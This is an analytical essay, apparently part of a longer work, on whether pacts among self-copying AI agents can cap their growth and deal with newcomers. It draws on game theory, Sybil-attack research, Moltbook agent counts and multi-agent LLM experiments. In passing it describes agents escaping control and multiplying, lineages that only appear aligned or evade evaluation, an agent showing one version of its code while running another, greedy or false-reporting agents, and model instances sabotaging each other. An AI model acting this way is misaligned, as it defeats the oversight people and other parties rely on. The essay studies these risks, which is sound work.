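A superorganism of copies would start from an upload saved when its loyalties were known. Its members could test copies of that saved state in staged situations and inspect their software. They could then run as many copies as they needed, delete each one before experience changed its values, and replace it with a fresh copy. The copies would have agreed to this in advance. Shulman thinks a superorganism could avoid excess copying without a law requiring it, for instance to keep the wages of a valuable upload from collapsing.

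Two rival superorganisms could also police a treaty together by contributing copies to joint inspection teams, where any member could report a suspected violation. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would let a country admit them with less fear that they would pass its secrets to the other side.

All this depends on copies that don't mind being replaced. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But the teleporter creates a successor, and copies of the same agent are more like siblings. Pummer thinks that when one person divides into two, neither has reason to care about the other as he would about his own future self. Shulman answers that an agent which cares equally about two copies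 it is going to make will want them to care about each other, and can train them to. A common origin alone does not guarantee this, since instances of one model sabotaged each other in Anthropic's experiment.

Copies that are loyal to one another also won't necessarily be loyal to the pact. A superorganism would keep a restraint agreement while the agreement served its aims, and could abandon it all at once. It would be hard to deter, too. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own members to retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for a population of separate individuals, but a superorganism could replace the dead using the captured hardware and might regard the loss as routine.

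Regularly resetting an agent to a saved state could preserve its promise well if the state was saved just after the signing, since every copy would remember the promise as recent. If the state was saved before the signing, each reset brings back an agent that never promised. In both cases, the copies don't retain anything about how the pact has worked, and any terms the other members renegotiate with them are lost at the next reset.

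Competition puts agents that copy themselves faithfully at a disadvantage. Shulman expects strong pressure to adopt edits that raise output at some risk of insanity or changed values when a small gain in productivity would let a lineage expand enormously and falling behind might kill it. A pact that holds relieves its members of much of that pressure, but outsiders go on experimenting, and members find it harder to keep copying faithfully as the outsiders pull ahead.

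Exact copies also share weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could experiment on copies of a digital mind until it found something that reliably changed that mind, then use it on all the others. An outsider that stole one member of a lineage of 91 identical agents might use this method to turn the other 90 against the pact.

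## Trusting newcomers that have no track record

Suppose the fourth agent breaks the cap and the other nine stop dealing with it. It could copy itself to another machine, delete the original and apply to join under a new name. It would look to the nine much like the eleventh agent, with no record of keeping or breaking promises. Trusting all newcomers would let the cheat back in, but distrusting them all would turn away agents that would have kept to the cap.

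People ran into this problem on the internet long before software agents did. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells how a woman joined an online support group with an invented eating disorder. When the members found out and chased her away, she joined other groups with other stories. After a similar deception in a group of about 400 parents of premature babies, members began checking that people really were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

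### A game in which players can change their names

Friedman and Resnick model the problem as a game with many rounds. In each round, players meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of new players arrive, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody can see who is using it.

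Cooperation is easy to sustain when players have permanent names. Players cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, but defect against anyone who broke this rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 now and, if still playing, loses 2 in the next round. Cheaters therefore lose more than they gain on average, as long as fewer than half the players leave each round.

When players can change names freely, a cheat can defect, drop its name and return as a newcomer, with whom everybody cooperates. It gets a payoff of 2 in every round, while honest players get at most 1. But every other player can do the same, and if they all do, they all get 0.

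The players could agree that after a single defection by anyone, all of them will defect forever. Taking a new name wouldn't protect a defector from this punishment, so nobody would cheat for gain. But one mistake would end cooperation for good. If 1,000 players each slip 1% of the time, about ten slip in every round, and only one round in 23,000 is free of mistakes. A player who enjoys causing trouble could also end cooperation on purpose. Limiting the punishment to a few rounds doesn't help a large population, because a new mistake triggers the punishment again almost at once.

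### Making newcomers pay dues

Cooperation returns if newcomers have to "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate with everyone. Veterans, whose names have a record of following the rules, cooperate with each other but defect against newcomers with probability q. A player who cheats will want a new name, but then faces those defections again as a newcomer.

The dues have to be just large enough to cancel the 1 that a cheat gains. The cheat is still playing in the next round with probability 1 − α. If it then meets a veteran, it loses 2 whenever the veteran defects. If it meets another newcomer, it misses the chance to exploit that newcomer, which would have brought it 1 more. Leaving mistakes aside, its expected loss in a large population is

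(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = (1 − α)(2 − α)q

Cheating stops paying when this reaches 1, so the smallest sufficient q is 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

These defections are a real waste. Two players who cooperate get 2 between them, but a veteran and the newcomer it exploits get only 1. A fraction α(1 − α) of all players are veterans who have met a newcomer, and they defect with probability q, so the average loss per player per round is

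α(1 − α)q = α/(2 − α)

| New players each round | Chance that a veteran exploits a newcomer | Loss per player per round | Loss per player over a whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.005 | 0.50 of 100 |
| 10% | 58% | 0.053 | 0.53 of 10 |
| 25% | 76% | 0.143 | 0.57 of 4 |

Each player therefore loses a little over half a unit in total, however long it stays. At 10% turnover, a newcomer's first-round payoff averages about −0.05, compared with 1 if names were permanent. It later recovers about half of the difference by exploiting later newcomers.

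The model keeps the population constant, but software agents might multiply. If nobody left and the population doubled every round, half the players would always be newcomers. By the same reasoning, veterans would have to exploit newcomers two thirds of the time, and a sixth of the gains from cooperation would be lost.

Friedman and Resnick give examples of dues outside the model. Sellers on eBay might send goods to a known buyer immediately but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send their card first and hope the other would send theirs. A restraint agreement could similarly give new members a lower cap for a trial period.

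That would be harder than in the model, where a newcomer has no other game to join. An agent in the data centre could decline the trial period and grow outside the pact, so dues high enough to deter cheats may also deter honest agents from signing. The stakes in the model are also the same in every round, but if a member could seize half the machines in one betrayal, it would gain far more than it could lose in a trial period. Such an agent might complete the trial period, behave well for years and then cheat once.

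### Why no other arrangement does much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that there is very little room for a cleverer rule that spares newcomers, even though it seems wrong to punish those who have done nothing. If fewer than 30% of players are new each round and the population is large compared with one over the rate of mistakes, no equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only its own) gives players noticeably more on average than 1 − α/(2 − α).

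The proof starts from the requirement that veterans, on average, do enough better than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and start again. In a large population, treating newcomers harshly only after a round with many defections, so that most of the dues fall on actual cheats, does little to deter cheating. One more defection hardly changes the total, so a player who is thinking of cheating has almost no effect on how newcomers fare in the next round.

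The gap between veterans' and newcomers' payoffs therefore has to come from how players treat newcomers in general. The remaining step is to find the way of creating it that has the smallest total loss. When a veteran exploits a newcomer, the veteran gains 1 and the newcomer loses 2, so a total loss of 1 creates a gap of 3. Newcomers could instead play for low stakes until they have built up a record, but that is less efficient because no veteran gains what they lose.

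Small pacts can do better than the theorem suggests. Friedman and Resnick mention a rule that waives newcomers' dues after any round without a defection. If ten agents each defect by accident 1% of the time, about 90% of rounds have no defection, so most newcomers would owe no dues. With 1,000 agents, almost every round has a defection, so almost every newcomer would owe them. A pact can therefore trust newcomers while it is small, but becomes less able to as they join.

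### Entry fees and identifiers for life

The simplest alternative is to charge for names. A cheat would have to buy a new name after each betrayal, so veterans could cooperate with newcomers from the start. If the players shared the fees, the money would not be wasted, but some would then stay just to collect their share, and anyone who expected to leave soon would not get the fee back.

If the fees go elsewhere, differences in wealth become the main problem. Friedman and Resnick imagine a game with 10% turnover in which rich players value money a hundredth as much as poor players do. The fee would have to be about 111 to stop a rich player from cheating, but a lifetime of full cooperation is worth only 10 to a poor player, so either the poor stay out or the rich cheat whenever they like. In a restraint agreement, the rich player would often be an outsider that had grown quickly, the kind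 of applicant members have most reason to worry about.

Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity, makes sure that it has not already issued that person an identifier for the same forum, and certifies a pseudonym. It can do this without learning the pseudonym by using what cryptographers call a blind signature. Friedman and Resnick compare this method to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that contains a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which the signer never reads.

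Players may still use ordinary names, but the others defect against anyone who does, so everyone chooses the lifetime identifier. A newcomer with a lifetime identifier cannot have cheated earlier under another name, so veterans can cooperate with it immediately. Everyone then cooperates, except when someone makes a mistake.

All this assumes that every player starts with one real identity that the intermediary can check. Friedman and Resnick admit that someone might borrow other people's identities to get extra identifiers, but expect most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. But a software agent could make another agent to apply on its behalf.

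### False identities without a central authority

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines what happens in a computer network when nobody can check real identities. In a "Sybil attack", one participant poses as many. The paper focuses on networks that keep copies of a file on several machines in case some fail. If one attacker secretly owns all those machines, the extra copies give no protection.

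Without a trusted authority, two strangers can prove directly that they are separate participants only by doing something that one could not do alone. A member might send each a puzzle and allow just enough time for one machine to solve one. But the puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 50 times as much computing power can solve 50 and pass as 50 participants. The tests also have to be simultaneous. Otherwise an attacker can reuse one machine for test after test and collect as many identities as it likes.

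Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. If ten members' approval is enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker with ten false identities can admit any number of others. Even a weak attacker can get several identities if members test applicants at different times, because it can present a different identity to each group of ten. With 1,000 honest members, it would get 100 identities.

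Douceur concludes that a system without an authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources and all test each other at the same time. If members vouch for others, the number of members required to vouch for a participant must also exceed the number of dishonest participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system. Simultaneous testing would be especially difficult in a restraint agreement whose members expect newcomers, because they would have to test everybody again whenever an agent applied. Resources would also become unequal if outsiders were growing faster than signatories.

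A puzzle only tests how many machines are available, so it cannot distinguish one agent with ten machines from ten agents with one each. This is a serious problem if the pact gives each lineage one share, or if members want to know whether an applicant has cheated before, but not if the pact only limits the total number of machines in use.

Some systems that seem to have no authority depend on a hidden one. A network that identifies members by their internet addresses relies on whoever assigns the addresses, and one that uses keys built into hardware relies on the manufacturer. The company that runs the data centre could be that authority for the ten agents, because it knows which account pays for each machine, though it may not know when two accounts belong to the same customer.

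### Identifiers for AI agents

Proof-of-personhood systems try to give every human exactly one identifier, using biometric data or a person's social connections. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, explains that this does not work for agents because an agent has no body to scan and anyone can duplicate it at almost no cost. According to the paper, no current standard can guarantee that two AI voters are distinct.

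The paper suggests that an agent's uniqueness might be established by a fingerprint of its model, a statement from its operator, or collateral that the operator would lose. Each would help with only part of the problem. A thousand instances of the same model would share one fingerprint. An operator's statement is only as reliable as the operator, and collateral is much like an entry fee, so it restrains poor operators more than rich ones.

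*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes existing protocols that let agents find one another across the internet using decentralised identifiers, which do not depend on a central registry. Such an identifier can help an agent build a record, but it does not stop the agent's operator from creating another. Ruan also compared agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, with a list of 64 functions that a lasting society needs. The agents covered at most 19% of these functions, nearly all of them technical, and Ruan found almost no active governance.

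How hard it is to identify agents depends on who runs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that runs every agent can issue the identifiers itself. Open environments are much closer to the network Douceur studied, and the report lists standards for agent identity among the infrastructure that is still missing.

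### Counting the agents on Moltbook

Since people and companies are easier to identify than agents, a pact could tie every agent to an owner and count the owners. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives some idea of how well that would work. The security company Wiz found an exposed database from the site that listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. The site set no limit on registrations, so anyone could create millions of agents with a short program. It also had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

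The ratio of 88 agents to one owner is probably misleading. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the site, had told his own agent to register a million users. If those million were part of the 1.5 million, they made up two thirds of the population, and the remaining agents came to about 29 per owner.

Researchers later reached very different estimates of how many agents shared a controller. *Form Without Function* (2026) linked agents to 106,916 accounts on the social network X and found that 99.99% of these accounts controlled exactly one agent. The paper concludes that the site had no bot farms. But it also classes 71.1% of the accounts as ghost accounts, and counting accounts cannot show whether one person opened several.

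Other signs point to more shared control. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), 31% of 22,020 agents belonged to groups of three or more with the same basic name, including 167 variants of "coalition_node". Some of these matches may be coincidences, since 125 agents had variants of the name "Gpt". *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked mainly at behaviour, such as identical posts and agents replying to themselves, and found at least one sign of common control in 13.7% of 27,270 agents. In the largest case, the same instruction to create cryptocurrency tokens appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. The samples and methods differ, and none of the methods would detect an operator who varied both the names and the posts.

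Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, as DW reported. A Meta vice-president described the site in an internal post as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered" to humans, according to CryptoRank, which cites Axios. By the end of April, Moltbook claimed to have about 205,000 human-verified agents among 2.9 million registered ones. A pact that admitted only verified agents would have excluded 93% of registered agents, though many were probably inactive. In an earlier count that Ruan cites, only 12% of some 770,000 registered agents had been active.

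Tying agents to owners would let a pact hold each owner responsible for all of their agents, however many there were. But it would do nothing about an AI system that had escaped its owner's control and was copying itself.

### A greedy newcomer among cooperating agents

Friedman and Resnick assume players who calculate exactly which strategy benefits them most. Agents built on language models may instead trust a newcomer that they should suspect, or persuade it to behave better. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse* using GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In one version, they fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit, so five agents can safely take ten tons each from a full lake. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses. The other versions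 use pasture or clean river water instead of fish, with the same arithmetic.

Four agents running on GPT-4o, the best model in the study, had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of the others, and it knew nothing of what had happened before. The table compares these runs with ordinary ones, in which five agents started together.

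| | No greedy newcomer | Greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted all 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average gain | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality of gains (100 = equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Harvests above the sustainable level | 10.8% | 15.7% |

Each of the three versions was run five times, so the survival rates appear to be eight of 15 runs against five of 15. If the newcomer made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time. The fall in gains is more convincing, although part of it may be because the newcomer could harvest for only nine months.

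The original four agents could not fine or expel the newcomer, but they could talk to it. In one run that Piatti and colleagues describe, it took a large harvest in the fourth month, then cut back after the others explained their practice. A newcomer that cared only about consuming as much as possible would have no reason to listen. Models have also improved since GPT-4o, and a newer one might be better at persuading a greedy newcomer to cut back, or more effective as a greedy newcomer itself.

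### One defector and two

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a different game. Each of five agents gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and is divided equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it contributes. When all five agents ran on the same model, with no communication and nobody to punish free riders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents always contributed something and Qwen Plus agents never did.

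When the agents could talk, four Claude agents kept one Qwen agent cooperating at a rate of 99.5% over 20 rounds, even though they had no power to punish it. Like Qwen, Grok 3 rarely contributed when left to itself. In groups that contained both models, both had drifted towards contributing nothing by the end. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector among five agents, but not two.

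However, in one of the study's groups, which left out Grok, Qwen was the only habitual defector among five different models, and removing the manager still reduced cooperation by at least nine percentage points. The identity of the other four models seems to have mattered as well as the number of defectors. The measure of cooperation is also generous, because an agent that put in a single token counted as cooperating. The defectors were also present from the first round, so they had no established practice to disrupt.

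Enforcement affected cooperation more than peers did. When the groups elected a manager who could spend tokens to fine or reward members, all six mixtures of models reached 99% to 100% cooperation, including those with two defectors. Qwen groups contributed much more often under a manager but kept breaking promises.

### Expelling members

Members might prefer expelling an agent to fining it repeatedly. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents in a GovSim fishery wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them. The laws could limit catches, move savings between agents or exile a member permanently. While fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75.0%. In another version, the lake shrank until it could not feed all five.

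The agents often proposed exile but almost never approved it. Of 2,171 proposals, 16.9% were bills whose preview named the agent to be exiled, and only 1.6% of those bills passed. Rehm then tested versions of one exile law in controlled votes. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would exile, but 55% of the time when the exile would happen only in a future crisis.

These exiles were meant to leave fewer agents to feed, and the exiled agents had not necessarily done anything wrong. Voters might be more willing to expel a newcomer that had emptied the lake. Even so, the result suggests that a pact should settle its expulsion rule before there is anyone to expel. Exiled agents in the simulation also could not return. The vote would have achieved very little if an exiled agent could have come back the next day under another name.

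### Keeping a record of reliability

Members can enforce a cap only if they find out who is breaking it, and they may have to rely on one another's reports. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, ran simulations in which agents marketed products, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery, and could report one another for breaking the rules. Half the agents in each simulation were bad. Some had instructions to win by any means, and others ran on a model trained on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice.

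When every report led to removal, bad agents used reports to get rid of competitors. With the specially trained agents, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot simulations. In the fishery simulation, the same bad agents mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt suggest they did this out of self-interest, since anyone who overfishes leaves less for the rest. A restraint agreement over a shared resource might benefit similarly, because even a selfish member has a reason to report other members' cheating.

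The most dependable of five enforcement rules kept a reliability score for each agent, and it ranked best or second best in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. Every agent starts at 2/3, which is high enough for a single report to trigger an investigation. Accurate reports raise the score, and false ones lower it, with a heavier penalty each time. If the basic penalty is three times the weight of an accurate report, one false report cuts the score to 1/3 and a second cuts it to 1/6. The system then investigates only if other agents report the same target or the discredited agent keeps reporting it.

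A discredited agent that could take a new name would immediately return to a score of 2/3. The rule therefore works only if identities last, as they did in the simulations, where nobody joined after the start or changed names. The members could start newcomers at a much lower score, but then they would tend to ignore an honest newcomer that reported cheating. Ye and Steinhardt leave changing populations to future work.

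All of these experiments were small and short. Piatti, Seyedin and Rehm used groups of five for at most 20 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt's main runs had up to 64 agents and lasted 15 rounds. So few rounds give an agent little time to build trust and then exploit it.

More importantly, no newcomer could multiply. Suppose the fifth agent joins the GovSim lake in the fourth month and doubles its numbers every month after that. If each agent takes ten tons, the amount that was safe with five agents, the six agents in the fifth month take 60 of the lake's 100 tons, and the remaining 40 grow back to only 80. The eight agents in the sixth month take all 80. No agent has exceeded its quota or lied, so even a complete and accurate record of each agent's conduct would contain no wrongdoing.

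## Whether signatories must control the creation of agents

The fishers in that simulation could save the lake by keeping their number at five. They could also save it without controlling the creation of agents, by limiting their total catch to 50 tons a month however many fishers there were.

Whether signatories must control the creation of agents depends on how effective their other rules are. Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that controlling creation would not be enough to restrain ruthless competitors, and that only a singleton could do so.

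### Bostrom's argument step by step

1. If nothing interferes, agents that devote everything to growth outgrow agents that do not.
2. There are only two ways to stop them from taking over: preventing such agents from arising, or changing conditions so that restraint pays.
3. Prevention fails on its own, because some such agents exist already and others will emerge through learning and recombination.
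4. Changing what pays fails if a competitor outside the arrangement escapes it.
5. Only a singleton has no outside competitors.
6. So only a singleton can stop agents devoted to growth from taking over.

Bostrom does not claim to know that growth wins by default, and asks only what would follow if it did.

The case against relying on prevention is fairly strong. To stop agents from changing as they learn and exchange modules, a society might have to ban experiment and reorganisation, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself. It would also have to get rid of the people who already want to multiply without limit, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to do that. Prevention could still help where a specific danger is clear and easy to avoid. Bostrom's example is a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

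A government could tax agents that have given up everything except work and subsidise those with richer lives. Bostrom prefers this to a ban because the work-only agents could still do the tasks at which they are most useful. Private spending on richer lives would probably fall short. A million people may all want such lives to continue into the distant future, but each can see that their own contribution would make no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

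A policy like this can work where it is adopted and still fail overall. If one data centre taxes growth and grows at 5% a year, while an equally large one does not and grows at 8%, the first will hold less than 6% of their combined total after a century, even if restrained agents flourish within it. Selection then operates between data centres instead of between agents. The same could happen between countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that countries with environmental rules or legal protections for digital beings may fall behind those without them.

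All this assumes that restraint slows growth. Bostrom makes an exception for policies that maximise total productivity, and although he thinks favouring richer lives cannot be such a policy, a restraint agreement might be one. If the ten agents had been spending a third of their resources on outbidding one another, a pact that ended the bidding could let them grow faster than a data centre where it continued. Such a local pact could survive without a singleton.

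### How much the conclusion claims

Bostrom uses "singleton" to cover much more than a world government, so the conclusion is not necessarily a call for one. A democratic world state, a dictatorship, an all-powerful machine and a stable alliance of leading powers would all qualify. So would a moral code that told agents to favour others who followed it, if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it. *What is a Singleton?* even includes a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same goals.

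All of these can solve global coordination problems, so the conclusion is close to the claim that a global failure of coordination needs a global solution. A restraint agreement that covered every agent, enforced itself and coped with newcomers would be a singleton by this definition. The argument is therefore no reason for the ten signatories to prefer a ruler to a pact.

It does rule out a set of separate regional pacts, as well as a pact that every living agent has signed but that cannot deal with agents created later. Bostrom adds that a singleton must also prevent challenges from inside, perhaps by using separate tax codes to change what is profitable and supplementing them with a ban on creating the most dangerous types of agent.

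### Creation, growth and conduct

Signatories can restrict which agents are created, how far agents grow, or what agents do. The ten in the data centre could require approval for every new agent, cap the number of machines each lineage uses, or forbid theft and sabotage.

Rules of conduct restrict newcomers the least. They are enough if agents do harm only through particular acts that someone can detect and stop in time. But they don't prevent an outsider from honestly buying up every machine.

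A limit on growth also covers the honest buyer. It can work even if ruthless newcomers keep appearing, since a ruthless agent confined to one machine can usually do little damage. But the members have to find a growing agent before it is too big to stop. If an unauthorised agent doubles every day and the members inspect every machine once a week, they will find at most 128 copies. If they inspect every 30 days, they could find about a billion, provided the machines can hold that many.

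In some circumstances, a single escape defeats a growth limit. An agent that leaves for unclaimed space with a head start may be impossible to catch. An agent that could trigger vacuum decay would be a threat without growing at all. An agent that can hide its growth may reveal itself only when it is stronger than the inspectors. The members have to act before such an agent exists or gets the means to escape.

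One blunt way to control the creation of agents is to deny them the ability to copy themselves, without judging which copies would be safe. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) recommends this for AI agents. If copies can vary, those best at spreading will become common, and their values may come to conflict with human ones. People could still make new agents, so signatories worried about even a single escape would have to screen those.

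### How good screening would have to be

Suppose that the signatories screen every new agent, but one creation in a million produces a dangerous agent that passes. This would happen if one new agent in a thousand were dangerous and the screening caught 99.9% of them. If p is the chance that a creation slips through and N is the number of creations, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

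With ten million creations, the average number of escapes, pN, is 10, and the chance of at least one is about 99.995%. If an agent's copies doubled in number every week, there would be ten million in less than six months.

| Creations that slip through | 100,000 agents made | 10 million made | 10 billion made |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 9.5% | 99.995% | Practically certain |
| One in a billion | 0.01% | 1% | 99.995% |
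| One in a trillion | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 1% |

The human body has a similar problem with its cells. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, note that human cancer typically requires six or seven mutations in the same cell, each expected to take far longer than a lifetime. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. If each cell counts as one trial, the failure rate is about one in 60 trillion.

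The formula is wrong for exact copies because it treats each creation as an independent risk. If all ten million agents are copies of one original, a single mistake about the original lets them all in. The chance of any escape is then only one in a million, but the average number of escapes is still ten, because if one agent escapes, all ten million do.

Mistakes may also become more frequent. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), imperfect evaluation can favour AI lineages that only appear aligned with human aims, or that evade control. An agent that passes an evaluation by luck may have descendants that pass for the same reason. As the population grows, people also have less time to correct each agent.

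Bostrom suggests that a singleton could keep raising its standards of verification, so that the chance of defection approaches zero. Whether that would be enough depends on how quickly creation speeds up. Suppose the number of new agents doubles every year and the expected number of escapes in the first year is 0.001. If the failure rate per agent halves each year, the expected number of escapes stays at 0.001 a year, and the chance of an escape within a thousand years is 63%. If the failure rate falls to a quarter each year, the expected total never exceeds 0.002.

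A pact that can find and shut down escaped agents does not need such strict screening of new ones. If ten out of ten million agents escaped, enforcement would keep the escapees to a tiny share of the population, by the balance described earlier between new outsiders and enforcement. But if those ten escaped beyond the reach of enforcement, successful screening of the rest would hardly matter.

### Assadi's three conditions

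Bostrom's conclusion leaves open whether restrained agents could survive without global coordination. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what might prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

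Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle stop such a process. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong multilateral coordination could let independent powers agree to avoid them. A strong defensive advantage could let each community ignore its competitors and live as it chose. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three are absent, its probability is at least

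P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone might give world government a 30% chance, coordination a 40% chance if there is no world government, and defence a 40% chance if there is neither. The chance of getting none of the three is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. To get this below 1% with equal probabilities, that person would have to give each one about 79%. The 25% figure is a minimum because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition. It also ignores the chance that humanity dies out first.

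The first two conditions are mostly compatible with Bostrom's view, since his singletons include world governments and stable alliances. Assadi thinks the boundary between government and coordination may be fuzzy, and is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s. The third condition is a real alternative to a singleton. For example, some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them by ship.

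Isolation is less useful against newcomers that arise inside the protected area. The sea kept farmers away from the islands, but it would not have stopped an islander from starting a farm. Similarly, signatories in a data centre that nobody can attack would still have to deal with whatever the agents there create. Defence also leaves unclaimed territory to whoever arrives first, so it satisfies only members who do not mind holding a shrinking share.

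### Coordination without a common authority

Assadi's example of coordination without a ruler is a fishing community in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers agreed to limit the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered locations, and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved to the next location every day, so everyone had a turn at each during the year. The fishers monitored and enforced the agreement themselves.

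Alanya's fishers managed without a central authority, but they still had to control entry. They had some advantages over the ten agents, since a fisher arriving at the day's location would probably notice a stranger already there, and boats could not be copied by the thousand overnight. The Montreal Protocol, another of Assadi's examples, did not limit membership, but new countries seldom appear and most need to trade.

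Newcomers also make it harder to commit to a bargain. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving it 60% of the disputed resources, but that would make it stronger, and it might then demand more. In a growing population, the balance of power could shift even if the bargain made nobody stronger. A lineage that was weak at signing might be the strongest a month later and have reason to renegotiate.

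Some writers expect advanced AI systems to make binding promises by showing one another their code and altering themselves so that they cannot break their word. Assadi is not convinced. If such systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about themselves from their code than we learn about ourselves from our brains. An agent might also show others one version of its code and run another.

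Software agents can already coordinate without a common authority, sometimes with bad results. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites an experiment in which pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level. A newcomer can undercut such a cartel, just as it can undercut a restraint agreement. According to the paper, selection sometimes produces cooperation, but only under conditions that AI deployment systematically violates. Where those conditions fail, the paper predicts arms races, exploitation and monopoly.

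Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code is probably the best candidate for bringing in new agents without requiring anyone to approve their creation. Once enough agents favour those who follow the code, a newcomer does better by adopting it. But selection among followers can weaken the code, because agents that enjoy its benefits without spending resources on enforcement may outgrow those that enforce it.

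*Interactive Alignment* (2026) tests codes of this kind in a simulated farming economy. AI agents grow hops or barley and have to trade to make beer, then decide how much of it to share with humans and how much to invest in expansion. They can also revise their own constitutions, the written principles that guide their choices. Some populations begin with only altruists and others with only enforcers, and their constitutions then drift. An altruist that gives away more beer has less to invest. But no agent can make beer alone, so the others can punish a selfish agent by refusing to trade with it.

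A locust that can make everything it needs has no such weakness. The members could restrain it only if they could stop it by force wherever it went. If they could do that reliably, they would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, whether or not they had a government.

### The case against controlling creation

In Greek myth, Cronus heard that his children would overthrow him, so he swallowed them as they were born. Carlsmith uses the story to show why preventing competitors is frightening, since rulers would destroy possible rivals before they had done anything. The story also illustrates the problem with screening, because Cronus swallowed five of his six children and the sixth, Zeus, overthrew him.

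Whoever decides which agents may exist can also exclude critics, commercial rivals and agents likely to vote against them. A growth cap is somewhat harder to abuse because it depends on how many machines an agent uses, which others can check, while a decision about creation often depends on predicting what the agent will want. A cap also allows new agents to exist and raise objections.

Abuse by a singleton could also last indefinitely. Bostrom notes that when a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to better places. A singleton faces none of these checks because there are no other states. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who warns that a global totalitarian government could stagnate without falling behind. Stagnation might even make it more stable, since avoiding all change would be easier than working out which changes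 threatened its power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that central control of AI could permanently impose values that much of the world rejects.

Central control also has less extreme dangers. Carlsmith mentions guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out and end experiment and discovery. People who favour central control tend to picture the version they would like best, and may get a much worse one.

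Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of unlimited competition would be. Locusts would probably have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, their world would contain plenty of consciousness. It might also be as varied as an ecosystem. Carlsmith is more doubtful that it would contain much pleasure or kindness to the weak, and expects it would still have wars.

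This uncertainty affects how much risk of tyranny the members should accept. Let a good restrained world be worth 1, a tyranny 0 and a competitive world v. If control always stops the locusts but has a chance t of producing a tyranny, it is worthwhile only when t is less than 1 − v. If competition would destroy 90% of the future's value, members could accept up to a 90% risk of tyranny. If Greenblatt is right that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of that value, they could accept only up to about 20%. The real limits are lower, since control may fail to stop the locusts and a cruel tyranny would be worth less than 0.

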